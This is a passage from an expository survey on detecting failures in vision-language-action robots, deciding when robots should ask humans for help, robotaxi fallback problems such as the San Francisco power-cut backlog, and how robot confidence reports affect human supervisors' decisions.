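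The second score measures whether the robot keeps changing its plan. A VLA often plans further ahead than it moves before planning again, so the unused end of one plan overlaps with the start of the next. Suppose the old plan put the hand at 10, 11 and 12 cm, and the new one puts it at 10, 8 and 6 cm. The average difference is 3 cm. A given mismatch matters more in a small, precise movement, so this difference is divided by the 4 cm that the hand covers in the new plan, which gives 0.75. A robot may have a good reason to change its plan once, so each new value counts for only 10% of a running average. This prevents some false alarms but delays real ones. If the mismatch jumps from 0 to 0.75 and stays there, the running average reaches only 0.49 after 10 plans.

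Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, also detect failures without training on examples of them. They make four copies of a VLA and add small random changes to some of the copies' learned weights. The original and the copies receive the same images and start from the same noise, and the failure score measures how much their proposed movements differ. If the training data clearly determine what to do, slightly different networks should propose similar movements. A simpler method is to run one network several times with different noise, but the results can vary for harmless reasons, such as when there are two equally good ways to reach around a cup.

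Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, also train a monitor on failed runs, as SAFE does, but use only the part of each failed run before the mistake. SAFE labels every moment of a failed run as a failure, so a monitor trained this way may learn what a dropped cup looks like, which is little help in preventing the drop. The new monitor also predicts which of 10 types of failure is coming, such as a failed grasp.

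### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these scores needs a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from earlier runs, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 successful runs and will accept false alarms on 5% of successful runs. They take the highest score from each run and use the 95th smallest of these 99 values as the threshold.

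This works because a new successful run, if it resembles the other 99, is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th by score. Its score exceeds the threshold only if it is among the five highest, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%. In general, with n runs and an allowed false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

Taking the highest score from each run matters because the monitor checks the robot many times per run. If each check had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a run with 100 checks would have a 99.4% chance of at least one false alarm.

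The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineers might have recorded. Any one set may have unusually low scores and give a threshold that is too low. There is a 44% chance that the threshold from one set will cause false alarms on more than 5% of future successful runs. Using the 98th smallest score instead would reduce this chance to 4%, but the monitor would miss more failures.

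Conformal prediction of this kind also doesn't limit missed failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the limit on false alarms but miss every failure. Lee and Har stress that the guarantee covers only successful runs in familiar conditions. It no longer applies if the hospital changes the cups or the lighting.

Podolinsky and colleagues use a related method, Learn-then-Test, to limit both kinds of error. Engineers choose a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum share of failures that the monitor must detect before they happen. The method looks for thresholds that meet both targets with 90% confidence, and returns none if the data don't support any.

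In 14 tests on simulated tasks, Learn-then-Test gave no threshold in four to seven cases, depending on the target. When it did give one, it met both targets every time on familiar tasks, whereas the conformal thresholds met the false-alarm target in only 57–71% of tests. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of the tests where it gave a threshold, compared with at most 21% for the conformal methods. The comparison favours Learn-then-Test because it leaves out the cases without a threshold, which were probably harder. But the lack of a threshold is still useful, since engineers can learn from it before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough for what they want.

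### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose the hospital robot fails on 2% of its runs, and the monitor catches 90% of failures but also raises false alarms on 5% of successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the robot fails 20 times and the monitor catches 18. It also raises an alarm on 49 of the 980 successful runs, so only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are real.

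In general, if π is the share of runs that fail, the probability that an alarm is real is

π · (detection rate) ÷ [π · (detection rate) + (1 − π) · (false-alarm rate)]

If half of all runs failed, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Researchers often test monitors on robots that fail this often because they need enough failures to study. In nine of the 12 groups of simulated tasks that Lee and Har used, more than 20% of runs failed. Engineers therefore can't assume that alarms will be as trustworthy on a reliable robot as they were in the test, even if the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same.

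Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few failures. If the hospital's monitor caught every failure, 29% of its alarms would be real. If it still caught 90% but raised false alarms on only 1% of successful runs, 65% would be real. The number of false alarms the hospital can tolerate depends on what the robot does after each one. Looking at the tray again takes a few seconds, but calling a porter 49 times for nothing is a serious burden.

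### How well VLA monitors perform

Researchers have tested these monitors with different measures and tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable. But Podolinsky and colleagues compared their monitor with SAFE on the same runs. Their score is the share of failures detected before they happened, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random would score about 20. The table uses the version of SAFE that they treat as the strongest learned baseline. GR00T is a VLA from NVIDIA, and LIBERO-X is a larger set of simulated tasks than LIBERO.

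| Test | SAFE, familiar tasks | New monitor, familiar tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | New monitor, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO with π0.5 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 34.9 | 47.9 |
| LIBERO with GR00T | 74.1 | 70.5 | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 64.6 | 67.9 | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 64.7 | 67.0 | 41.2 | 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 62.5 | 67.8 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| Real robot | 44.5 | 47.6 | 25.1 | 25.8 |

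Both monitors did much worse on unseen tasks. The new one had its clearest advantages with π0.5 and on skills missing from its training data. Its lead on new combinations nearly disappears against another version of SAFE, which scored 46.2. On the real robot, neither monitor did much better than random on new tasks. The scores also depend on when each failure began, which Podolinsky and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to judge from video.

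The new monitor checks each of the VLA's plans in about 0.12 milliseconds, while the VLA takes 54 milliseconds to generate one, so the monitor can give its result before the robot carries out the plan. It was less good at predicting the type of failure. On unseen real-robot tasks, its first choice was only 8% more accurate than always guessing the most common type.

Lee and Har tested their altered copies in 6,000 simulated runs with changes to objects, their positions or the surroundings. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Random guessing would score 50%. Their method averaged 76%, with individual results from 61% to 91%, while running a single network with different noise averaged 71%. On average, the alarm came 56% of the way through a failed run, compared with 49% for the simpler method. The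 timing averages leave out failures that the monitors missed.

On a real robot that had learned to pick up a green cup and was given a black one, the method's balanced accuracy was 83%. A monitor that measured only how unfamiliar the VLA's features were reached 91%. The real robot also needed much smaller random changes than the simulated robots did. Lee and Har chose the size of these changes using 30 runs, 10 of which were failures. At half the size used in the simulations, a failed run would usually have scored lower than a successful one. So although the method doesn't train on failures, it may need some to find the right size.

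Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six real tasks with two VLAs, using about 80 runs for each combination. Neither of its two scores was reliable by itself. The overlap between plans worked well when a failing robot moved jerkily, and the distance between features worked better when it kept repeating the same action. The combined monitor ranked in the top three of six methods on nearly every task and added 1–3 milliseconds to each plan. In simulation, it detected failures after 18% of the run on average with one VLA and 47% with the other. These averages cover different levels of precision and count a missed failure as detected at the end of the run.

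A monitor that checks whether the whole scene looks unfamiliar is poor at detecting failure. It may raise an alarm over a new poster on the pharmacy wall, yet miss a cup that is slightly too close to the edge of a tray and later falls off. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) therefore monitors relationships between pairs of things, such as the gripper and the cup or the cup and the tray. Before the robot starts work, a vision-language model analyses successful demonstrations to identify which relationships matter at each stage. A smaller network is trained to reproduce these results, so the robot doesn't need the larger model while it works. On three real tasks, balanced accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 65.2% for the best alternative tested, so focusing on the relevant objects helps, but the monitor still makes many mistakes.

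### Asking a vision-language model to watch

A general-purpose vision-language model might recognize problems that the other monitors miss, such as a robot that moves smoothly but is doing the wrong task. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model to judge from video whether a robot has failed and explain why. The model revises its judgement and explanation several times. It improved failure detection by up to 30% over previous methods, although detecting a failure on video is easier than predicting one.

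Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, tested how well three models could predict unsafe situations. They gave the models recordings from robots moving among people and obstacles, and asked them to classify each moment as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The correct answers came mostly from measured distances. For one robot, "unsafe" meant contact or a person within 0.6 m. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events. The researchers counted "potentially unsafe" as a warning, and considered a warning actionable if it left the robot enough time to react and stop but came no more than five seconds before it was needed.

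In the two settings with the highest coverage, the models warned of 84 of the 86 events (98%). This is weak evidence that they can predict danger, because a model that warned constantly would have covered all 86. The setting with the most actionable warnings produced 19 (22%). Of its other warnings, 49 came too early and 11 too late, and it missed seven events. With a one-second limit instead of five, nine of its warnings were actionable.

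The models were even worse at recognizing danger that was already present. They never correctly labelled more than 1.06% of the unsafe moments. The highest overall accuracy was 73.4%, but about 71.6% of the moments were safe, so labelling every moment "safe" would have been almost as accurate.

Farooq and colleagues used fairly small models (7–8 billion parameters), didn't train them for the task, and didn't tell them the distances that defined each category. Larger or specially trained models might do much better. But the models that classified moments best did not give the most useful warnings, so engineers have to test the timing of warnings as well as their number.

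### Failures that a monitor can't be sure to catch

The surprise test can't detect a danger unless the robot measures something that differs from its predictions. A wet floor may look dry, and a cup with the wrong patient's medicine may look exactly like the right one. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss failures in which the features and movements stay consistent, such as when a robot confidently stops or ignores an instruction. They warn against relying on the method alone for safety around people.

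A monitor can also make the same mistake as the robot. If a VLA misreads a label, its internal features may be the same as if it had read the label correctly, so a monitor that uses those features may detect nothing unusual. The altered copies in Lee and Har's method all come from the same network, so they may agree on the wrong cup. A separate vision-language model may also misread the label if it uses the same blurred image.

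This can make a monitor much less useful than its detection rate suggests. Suppose the robot picks the wrong cup once in 100 trips and the monitor catches 90% of errors. If the monitor catches every kind of error equally well, one wrong cup gets through per 1,000 trips. If all the wrong cups come from labels that the monitor also misreads, the rate stays at one in 100. A barcode scanner on the tray would be a more independent check, but it would also fail if the pharmacy had put the wrong barcode on the cup.

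Finally, an alarm can be correct but too late. A robot may be able to recover from a poor grasp, but not from dropping the medicine. Monitors of this kind can respond only so quickly, because they get new information only when the VLA makes a new plan. In the LIBERO-X tests, that happened every 0.4 seconds. If the hospital robot planned at the same rate while travelling at 1 m/s, it could move 0.4 m before the monitor received any sign of a new hazard. It would then need another 0.7 m to react and brake, even on a dry floor. The robot could therefore hit someone who stepped out 1 m in front of it, even if the monitor never made a mistake.

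## What a robot should do when it reaches its limits

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the robot has a better option than continuing. Suppose the hospital robot has picked up a cup with a smudged label and is 98% sure it's the right one. It could continue, look again, ask a nurse, hand the job to a porter, or stop. Even stopping has a drawback, because a patient is waiting for the cup.

### When asking is worth the cost

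Let p be the chance that the robot will fail on its own, L the cost of a failure and c the cost of asking. If the person always answers correctly, the robot should ask when

p · L > c

Suppose a robot has a 2% chance of mixing up a cup, and asking a nurse would take up $1 of the nurse's time. If the cup holds juice and a mix-up costs $5, the expected loss from not asking is 10 cents, so the robot shouldn't ask. If the cup holds medicine and a mix-up costs $10,000, the expected loss is $200, so the robot should ask. The break-even chance of a mix-up is the cost of asking divided by the cost of a mix-up, which is 20% for the juice and 0.01% for the medicine, so no single confidence threshold would suit both.

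People make mistakes too. If the nurse picks the wrong cup with probability h, the robot should ask when (p − h) · L > c. When h is as large as p, asking isn't worthwhile, however high the stakes. The rule also depends on an accurate p. A robot that estimates its chance of error at 0.005%, when it is actually 2%, will put the expected loss for the medicine at 50 cents and carry on without asking.

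The robot can compare the other options the same way, by adding each one's cost to the expected loss that remains after it. The invented figures below show how the best choice changes with the stakes.

| Option | Cost | Chance of a wrong cup afterwards | Best when a wrong cup costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Nothing | 2% | Less than $10 |
| Look again | $0.10 | 1% | $10 to $100 |
| Ask a nurse | $1 | 0.1% | $100 to $18,000 |
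| Hand over to a porter | $10 | 0.05% | $18,000 to $80,000 |
| Stop until someone collects the cup | $50 | 0% | More than $80,000 |

Retrying is attractive when a failed attempt does no damage. If a robot fails to grasp a cup one time in five, and each failure is independent of the others, three attempts in a row will all fail only 0.8% of the time. But if the robot has misjudged where the cup is, it may miss in the same way every time.

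*CycleVLA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA to estimate its progress through each step of a task. Near the end of a step, a vision-language model checks two camera views and decides whether to go on or return to an earlier step. To go back, the robot reverses its recorded movements. It then generates several possible movements and carries out the one most similar to the rest, because successful movements tend to cluster. On simulated tasks with altered cameras, lighting and layouts, this raised the success rate of π0.5 from 65.0% to 86.0%, although some of the gain may come from the extra training on individual steps. A real robot corrected about 80% of the failures that the researchers provoked. The robot can retry a missed grasp this way, but it can't undo a spill, because reversing the arm doesn't put objects back.

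### Asking when more than one step is plausible

Language models can be confident and wrong, which makes their own estimates of p unreliable. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed a system called KnowNo that corrects for this using examples with known answers. To their knowledge, it was the first use of conformal prediction, the method described earlier for setting alarm thresholds, in planning with language models. It works as follows:

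1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four possible next steps, A to D. The program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model picks the best option, and the program records the probability it gives to each letter. Comparing letters is fairer than comparing whole sentences, because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
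4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from those that remain, and the person stops the robot if none is right.

Suppose engineers want to keep the right option at least 85% of the time, and they calculate a threshold of 20% from the probabilities the model gave to the right answers in their examples. The robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter. If the model gives 55% to the plastic bowl and 35% to the metal one, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the model gives 90% to the plastic bowl, only that option remains, and the robot uses it without asking.

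If people always answer correctly, the plan can be wrong only when the program has discarded the right option. The guarantee therefore doesn't require the language model to be well calibrated. With a worse model, the program keeps more options, so the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5 on a set of kitchen tasks, the share of tasks in which the robot asked for help rose from 67% to 86%, while the share with a correct plan stayed at 87%.

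The risk of error builds up over the steps of a task, so KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. The target then applies to the full sequence. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that the assumption behind this calibration, that new cases resemble the calibration examples, is less plausible for sequences of decisions.

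Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots that sorted toy food in several steps and handled objects in an office kitchen.

| Result | Sorting | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target for correct plans | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Tasks completed | 74% | 76% |
| Tasks with a request for help | 92% | 67% |
| Tasks completed by a robot that never asked | 38% | 51% |

The robots met both planning targets, but the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks because the guarantee doesn't cover whether the arm can carry out the plan. The guarantee also assumes that the text describes the scene correctly. The robots asked for help very often, partly because the researchers had made the instructions ambiguous. A simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities reached a chosen total, needed even more help to plan equally well, asking at 72% of the sorting steps compared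 with 58% for KnowNo.

KnowNo also applies one error rate to every task it is calibrated for, however serious a mistake would be. Engineers could set a stricter rate for medicine, but limiting errors to one in 10,000 would take at least 9,999 examples. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step examples, so labeling that many would take around 37 hours. Ensuring that all the examples resembled the ward's real tasks might be harder.

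Later systems apply the idea to other sources of uncertainty. *LBAP* (2024) combines the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each step is feasible. The 2026 survey describes work that separates ambiguity from difficulty, which affects what the robot should ask for. If it doesn't know which cup to take, a nurse can tell it, but if it can't grip the cup, someone needs to carry it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a robot's movements. The robot generates several actions, predicts their results and describes them in words for a vision-language model to judge. The method then keeps a set of actions that should include the right one with a chosen probability. *SentryVLA* (2026) cites methods for VLAs that use the model's uncertainty about individual parts of its output to decide when to ask.

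### Learning how much supervision each situation needs

KnowNo decides whether to ask about a particular step, but a robot that makes the same trip every day could also learn where it usually needs help. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, give the robot four levels of autonomy:

- No autonomy: a person performs the action.
- Verified: the robot asks for approval before it acts.
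- Supervised: the robot acts while a person watches and can take over.
- Unsupervised: the robot acts alone.

The robot records when people approve, refuse or take over, and uses these records to predict how much human effort each level will require. Suppose approving a trip through a door takes 20 seconds of a porter's time. Supervising the trip takes 10 seconds, plus another 60 if the porter has to take over. If porters take over 30% of the time, supervision takes 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 seconds on average, so the robot should ask for approval. If they take over only 5% of the time, supervision takes 13 seconds on average, so the robot should choose supervision instead.

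People decide which levels the robot may use in each situation, and Basich and colleagues recommend tighter limits where failure would have serious consequences. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), the robot's policy may never select a level that isn't allowed. The robot must get a person's permission before trying a new level.

In a simulated campus delivery task, the robot at first asked for approval on 45.8% of its actions and did 41.7% alone. By the 150th trip, it did 87.5% alone, left the other 12.5% to people and no longer asked for approval. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to learn this for one route, and about 375 when the start and destination varied. The feedback came from help people were already giving, so it added no separate training work.

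Basich and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually find the optimal level of autonomy for each situation, provided that it keeps encountering every situation, people respond consistently, and they are willing to allow the levels it needs to try. Competence defined this way depends on the supervisors as well as the robot. If porters wrongly believe that the robot can't open a door, they will keep refusing permission and it will never learn to open that door alone. The robot may also lack the information it needs to understand their decisions. In one of the paper's examples, it can push doors open but not pull them, and can't tell which doors need pulling. Consistent feedback will then look random to it, and it may settle for more supervision than it needs.

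### Why stopping isn't always safe

Engineers also decide in advance which conditions a robot is designed to work in, called its operational design domain. For the hospital robot, these might be dry indoor floors and speeds of up to 1 m/s. If a burst pipe floods the corridor, the robot should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a safe stop.

The safest time to ask for help may be before the robot starts a manoeuvre. In another simulation, Basich and colleagues had a self-driving car pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. The car could wait for a person's approval before entering the lane. Waiting was no longer safe once the car was in the lane, so the researchers allowed only supervised driving or human control there.

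Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of driving automation, should include a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. In his view, a car that pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, while it waits for remote help, arguably belongs at level 3 instead of level 4. Broadly, a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over, whereas a level 4 system has to reach safety by itself.

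Moving out of the way can be dangerous too. NDTV's *Are Driverless Taxis Really The Future?* (2025) describes a 2023 accident in which a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually stopped operating. A car can drag someone only if it keeps moving, or moves again, after contact, so its behavior after an impact matters, as well as whether it avoids one.

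A self-driving car should pull over after a minor scrape, but not if someone may be under it. Suppose staying in the lane has an expected cost of $500 from the risk of another collision, while dragging a person would cost $5 million. The car should stay still unless the chance that someone is trapped is below 0.01%. To apply this rule, it has to assess what it hit and how sure it is. If it confidently mistakes a person for a traffic cone, it will pull over and make the accident worse.

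A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the original plan. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxi got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a driverless taxi that tried to pull over for safety during a storm and got stuck in a flooded church car park. A Waymo agent had to reverse it out, and the taxi then drove into water twice more. Waymo explained that the flooding began before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory, one of the signals it uses. Pulling over didn't help because the car apparently failed to recognize the water both on the road and in the car park.

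### When hundreds of cars ask at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, a surge in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion.

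Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Requests began to far exceed normal levels at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff or first responders had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo stresses that not all the stops were at dark signals and that some had ordinary causes such as traffic.

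The stranded cars needed help from people who were already dealing with an emergency, as well as from Waymo's assistants. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It also reports that one stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. First responders recorded moving stranded cars in at least four incidents, but Waymo knew of only two.

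A simple model shows how such a backlog can develop. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and its assistants can answer 60 requests a minute. If each car asks once every 20 minutes, the assistants receive 40 requests a minute and can keep up. Then suppose a power cut makes each car ask after every five minutes of driving. The assistants release 60 cars a minute, and each car drives for five minutes before asking again, so only about 300 cars are moving while the other 500 wait about eight minutes each. Doubling the number of assistants would cut the wait to less than two minutes, but on an ordinary day they would be busy only a third of the time.

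Each request may have been reasonable on its own. But when many cars ask at once, the wait for an answer can grow from a few seconds to several minutes, with the car stopped in the middle of a junction. A car that decides whether to ask based only on its own uncertainty can't account for this delay. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and is now adapting them to its current scale. The cars' record at dark signals also suggests that they could have crossed many junctions without asking, though the company hasn't published how often the assistants' answers prevented a mistake.

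It is hard to judge how many assistants would have been enough. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports that Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026), a secondary source, puts the number of assistants at about 70. Remote help can also be wrong as well as slow. The same Blasting News article reports that US accident investigators described a case in which an assistant told a car to pass a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing.

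Waymo has since added alerts for sudden increases in requests, and it can now mark an area as having a power cut. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a company director explains that cars in a marked area don't need to contact remote assistance at traffic lights that are out, so one instruction to the fleet can replace hundreds of separate answers. This should help in another power cut, but only if the company identifies the problem correctly and can still reach the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December outage also knocked out cellular networks. Smith recommends planning for lost communications and suggests that companies may need better ways to decide which requests to answer first. Some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so answering requests in the order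 they arrived might not have cleared the road.

### Problems since the power cut

Waymo's cars have continued to need rescuing in situations where permission to cross dark junctions wouldn't have helped. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes how crowds and road closures trapped about a dozen of them after a fireworks display in San Francisco on July 4, 2026, some until their batteries ran out. In November, the company paused its San Francisco service after cars stopped in flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

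In other incidents in November, cars kept going when they should have held back. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three cars drove into a construction zone on November 5. A video from the next day shows another car trying to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo said that its encounters with construction zones caused no collisions or injuries. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company later issued a recall covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. Hiring more remote assistants won't prevent errors like these if the car doesn't recognize that it needs help.

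## How explanations and confidence reports affect people's decisions

When the hospital robot asks a nurse for help or reports its confidence, the outcome depends on what she does next. A good report leads her to rely on the robot when it will succeed and to step in when it will fail. Her decisions can get worse even as she likes the robot more, feels safer near it and thinks she understands it better, so asking her about these attitudes, though easier, is no substitute for measuring her decisions.

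Suppose she is wary of the robot at first and decides before each trip whether to send it or carry the medicine herself. Over 100 trips, the robot would be on time for 80 and late for 20. The invented figures below compare an explanation that only makes her trust the robot more with reports that help her tell which trips would be late.

| | At first | After a reassuring explanation | With informative reports |
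|---|---|---|---|
| Trips she makes needlessly | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Late deliveries by the robot | 5 | 15 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 81 | 94 |

The reassuring explanation raises her trust and the number of correct decisions she makes, but it triples the late deliveries. She makes 16 fewer needless trips and 10 more late deliveries, so the explanation does more harm than good if a late delivery is more than 1.6 times as bad as a needless trip.

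### Supervising a robot that reports its confidence

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, measured decisions as well as trust. They recruited 155 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to guide a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could drive by hand, let the robot drive, switch between the two at any time, or give up. Driving into a crater ended the task. Debris knocked the robot off course only while it was driving itself. The map showed only the hazards near the robot and in areas it had already explored.

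On some tasks, the robot began by reporting its confidence in reaching the goal, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got informed reports, based on 100 simulations of the task, while others got reports that the program picked at random. Everyone also did some tasks without reports.

Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. Participants also gave up more often when they had a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been abandoned tasks rather than successes. The paper gives an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1, but its test statistic of 19.8 over 904 tasks implies √(19.8 ÷ 904), or about 0.15, which is a small effect. The test also treats the tasks as independent, although each person did several.

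Trust ratings rose slightly with informed reports, but not significantly. By comparison, people whose robot drove well rated its reliability and capability at least one standard deviation higher than people whose robot made random moves half the time. The reports therefore improved results without greatly changing how much people said they trusted the robot.

Conlon and colleagues also compared how many moves the robot and the person made. Participants took more control after a "bad" or "very bad" report and left more to the robot after a better one. Designers would want this when the reports are accurate, but people tended to follow inaccurate reports too. A robot that misjudges its own competence could therefore lead its supervisor to take over easy tasks and leave hard ones to the robot.

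Participants still let the robot drive some of the time after a poor report, and the paper suggests investigating whether they were biased towards automation. The bonus payments could also explain this. Participants started each task with 5 bonus points and lost 5 for a failure, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for each move by hand, so driving 30 squares by hand lost them as many points as giving up. Over that distance, even if manual driving never failed, letting the robot drive all the way lost fewer points on average as long as its chance of failure was below 60%.

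Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, report better performance, better choices of when to use autonomy, and increased trust. The paper describes a similar online navigation study, and Conlon's project summary, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, describes a study with 155 participants, so the two papers may share data and may not be independent evidence.

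Israelsen and colleagues describe a previous experiment in which 255 online supervisors approved or cancelled deliveries by the doughnut truck described earlier. Supervisors received rewards for successful deliveries, a heavy penalty if they approved a trip and the gang caught the truck, and a light penalty for cancelling. Those who saw reports on both the expected outcome and the quality of the planner completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. Their trust was only slightly higher, which Israelsen and colleagues consider a good sign. The deliveries were difficult, so a large rise in trust would have suggested that the reports merely reassured people.

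There is much less evidence from physical robots. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) describes 10 trials in which a cardboard box blocked a wheeled robot's path. The robot reported "very bad confidence", the supervisor drove it around the box, and it then reported "very good confidence" and finished by itself. The only supervisor was the paper's first author, although Israelsen and colleagues cite it among their studies of human participants. The robot also stopped in front of the box, so a supervisor might have noticed the problem without a report. Conlon has since run a study in which 21 people worked with a live robot while doing other tasks, but his summary, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, gives no results.

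### Explaining a failure to someone who can fix it

A confidence report helps a person decide whether to step in. Once the robot has failed, she also needs to know what to do. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which information helps people without technical training. A simulated robot had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter, and something went wrong. Participants received no explanation or one of four kinds, shown here for a robot that can't find the object:

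- **Failed action:** the robot could not find the object.
- **Failed action and context:** it could not find the object because the object is hidden from view.
- **Failed action and history:** it finished scanning the objects at its current location but could not find the right one.
- **All three:** it finished scanning, but could not find the object because the object is hidden from view.

Explanations with all three helped people most in identifying both the cause and a solution. An earlier paper, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), found that people chose significantly better remedies when the explanation included context than when it named only the failed action or when they got no explanation. This makes sense because "hidden from view" suggests moving whatever is in the way, while "could not find the object" could also mean that the camera is broken or the object is in another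 room.

Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to write such explanations, and found them as effective as the scripted ones, even in an office the network had not seen before. The experiments covered only failures that an ordinary user could be expected to understand. They also don't show what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong. If the camera is broken but the robot reports a hidden object, the helper may waste time moving things.

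Even an accurate request for help can fail if the helper doesn't know what it refers to. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied this with a browser game in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*. One person wrote a robot's request for help, and others had to act on it without asking questions. The helpers' tasks were to drive the robot to a hidden goal, connect two of its parts, fetch an object from another room, or find the robot and then repair it. "Expert" helpers had labels or a guide to the controls, while "novices" did the same tasks without them.

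In 1,302 trials, experts succeeded 76.2% of the time and novices 47.9%, even though the people writing the requests had been told what the helpers might not know. In the repair task, where parts had invented names such as "Vornak", novices did better when the request also described a part's shape or colour. Missing directions mattered less when people could find the room by exploring the building. A robot should therefore prioritize information that the helper can't easily discover alone.

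Ekpo and colleagues then tested 24 requests written by large language models on 70 more people. Experts succeeded 73.9% of the time and novices 57.5%, a gap of 16.4 points. Novices did better with these requests in all four tasks, but the researchers collected the two sets of results separately and caution that the comparison doesn't prove the models write better requests.

These figures also affect whether the robot should ask at all. If the robot's second attempt would succeed 60% of the time, asking an informed porter would improve its chances, but asking a visitor could reduce them.

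### When people trust the robot too much

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known evidence that people can trust robots too much. A robot first guided each participant through a building. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and the robot offered to lead the way out. All 26 participants followed it, although half of them had seen it navigate badly minutes before. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

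Participants may have assumed that a university experiment could not put them in real danger, so fewer people might follow a robot in a real fire. But the participants followed the robot despite direct evidence that it was unreliable. A robot that has lost its way in an emergency should therefore stop giving directions, since people may follow them even if the robot says its confidence is low.

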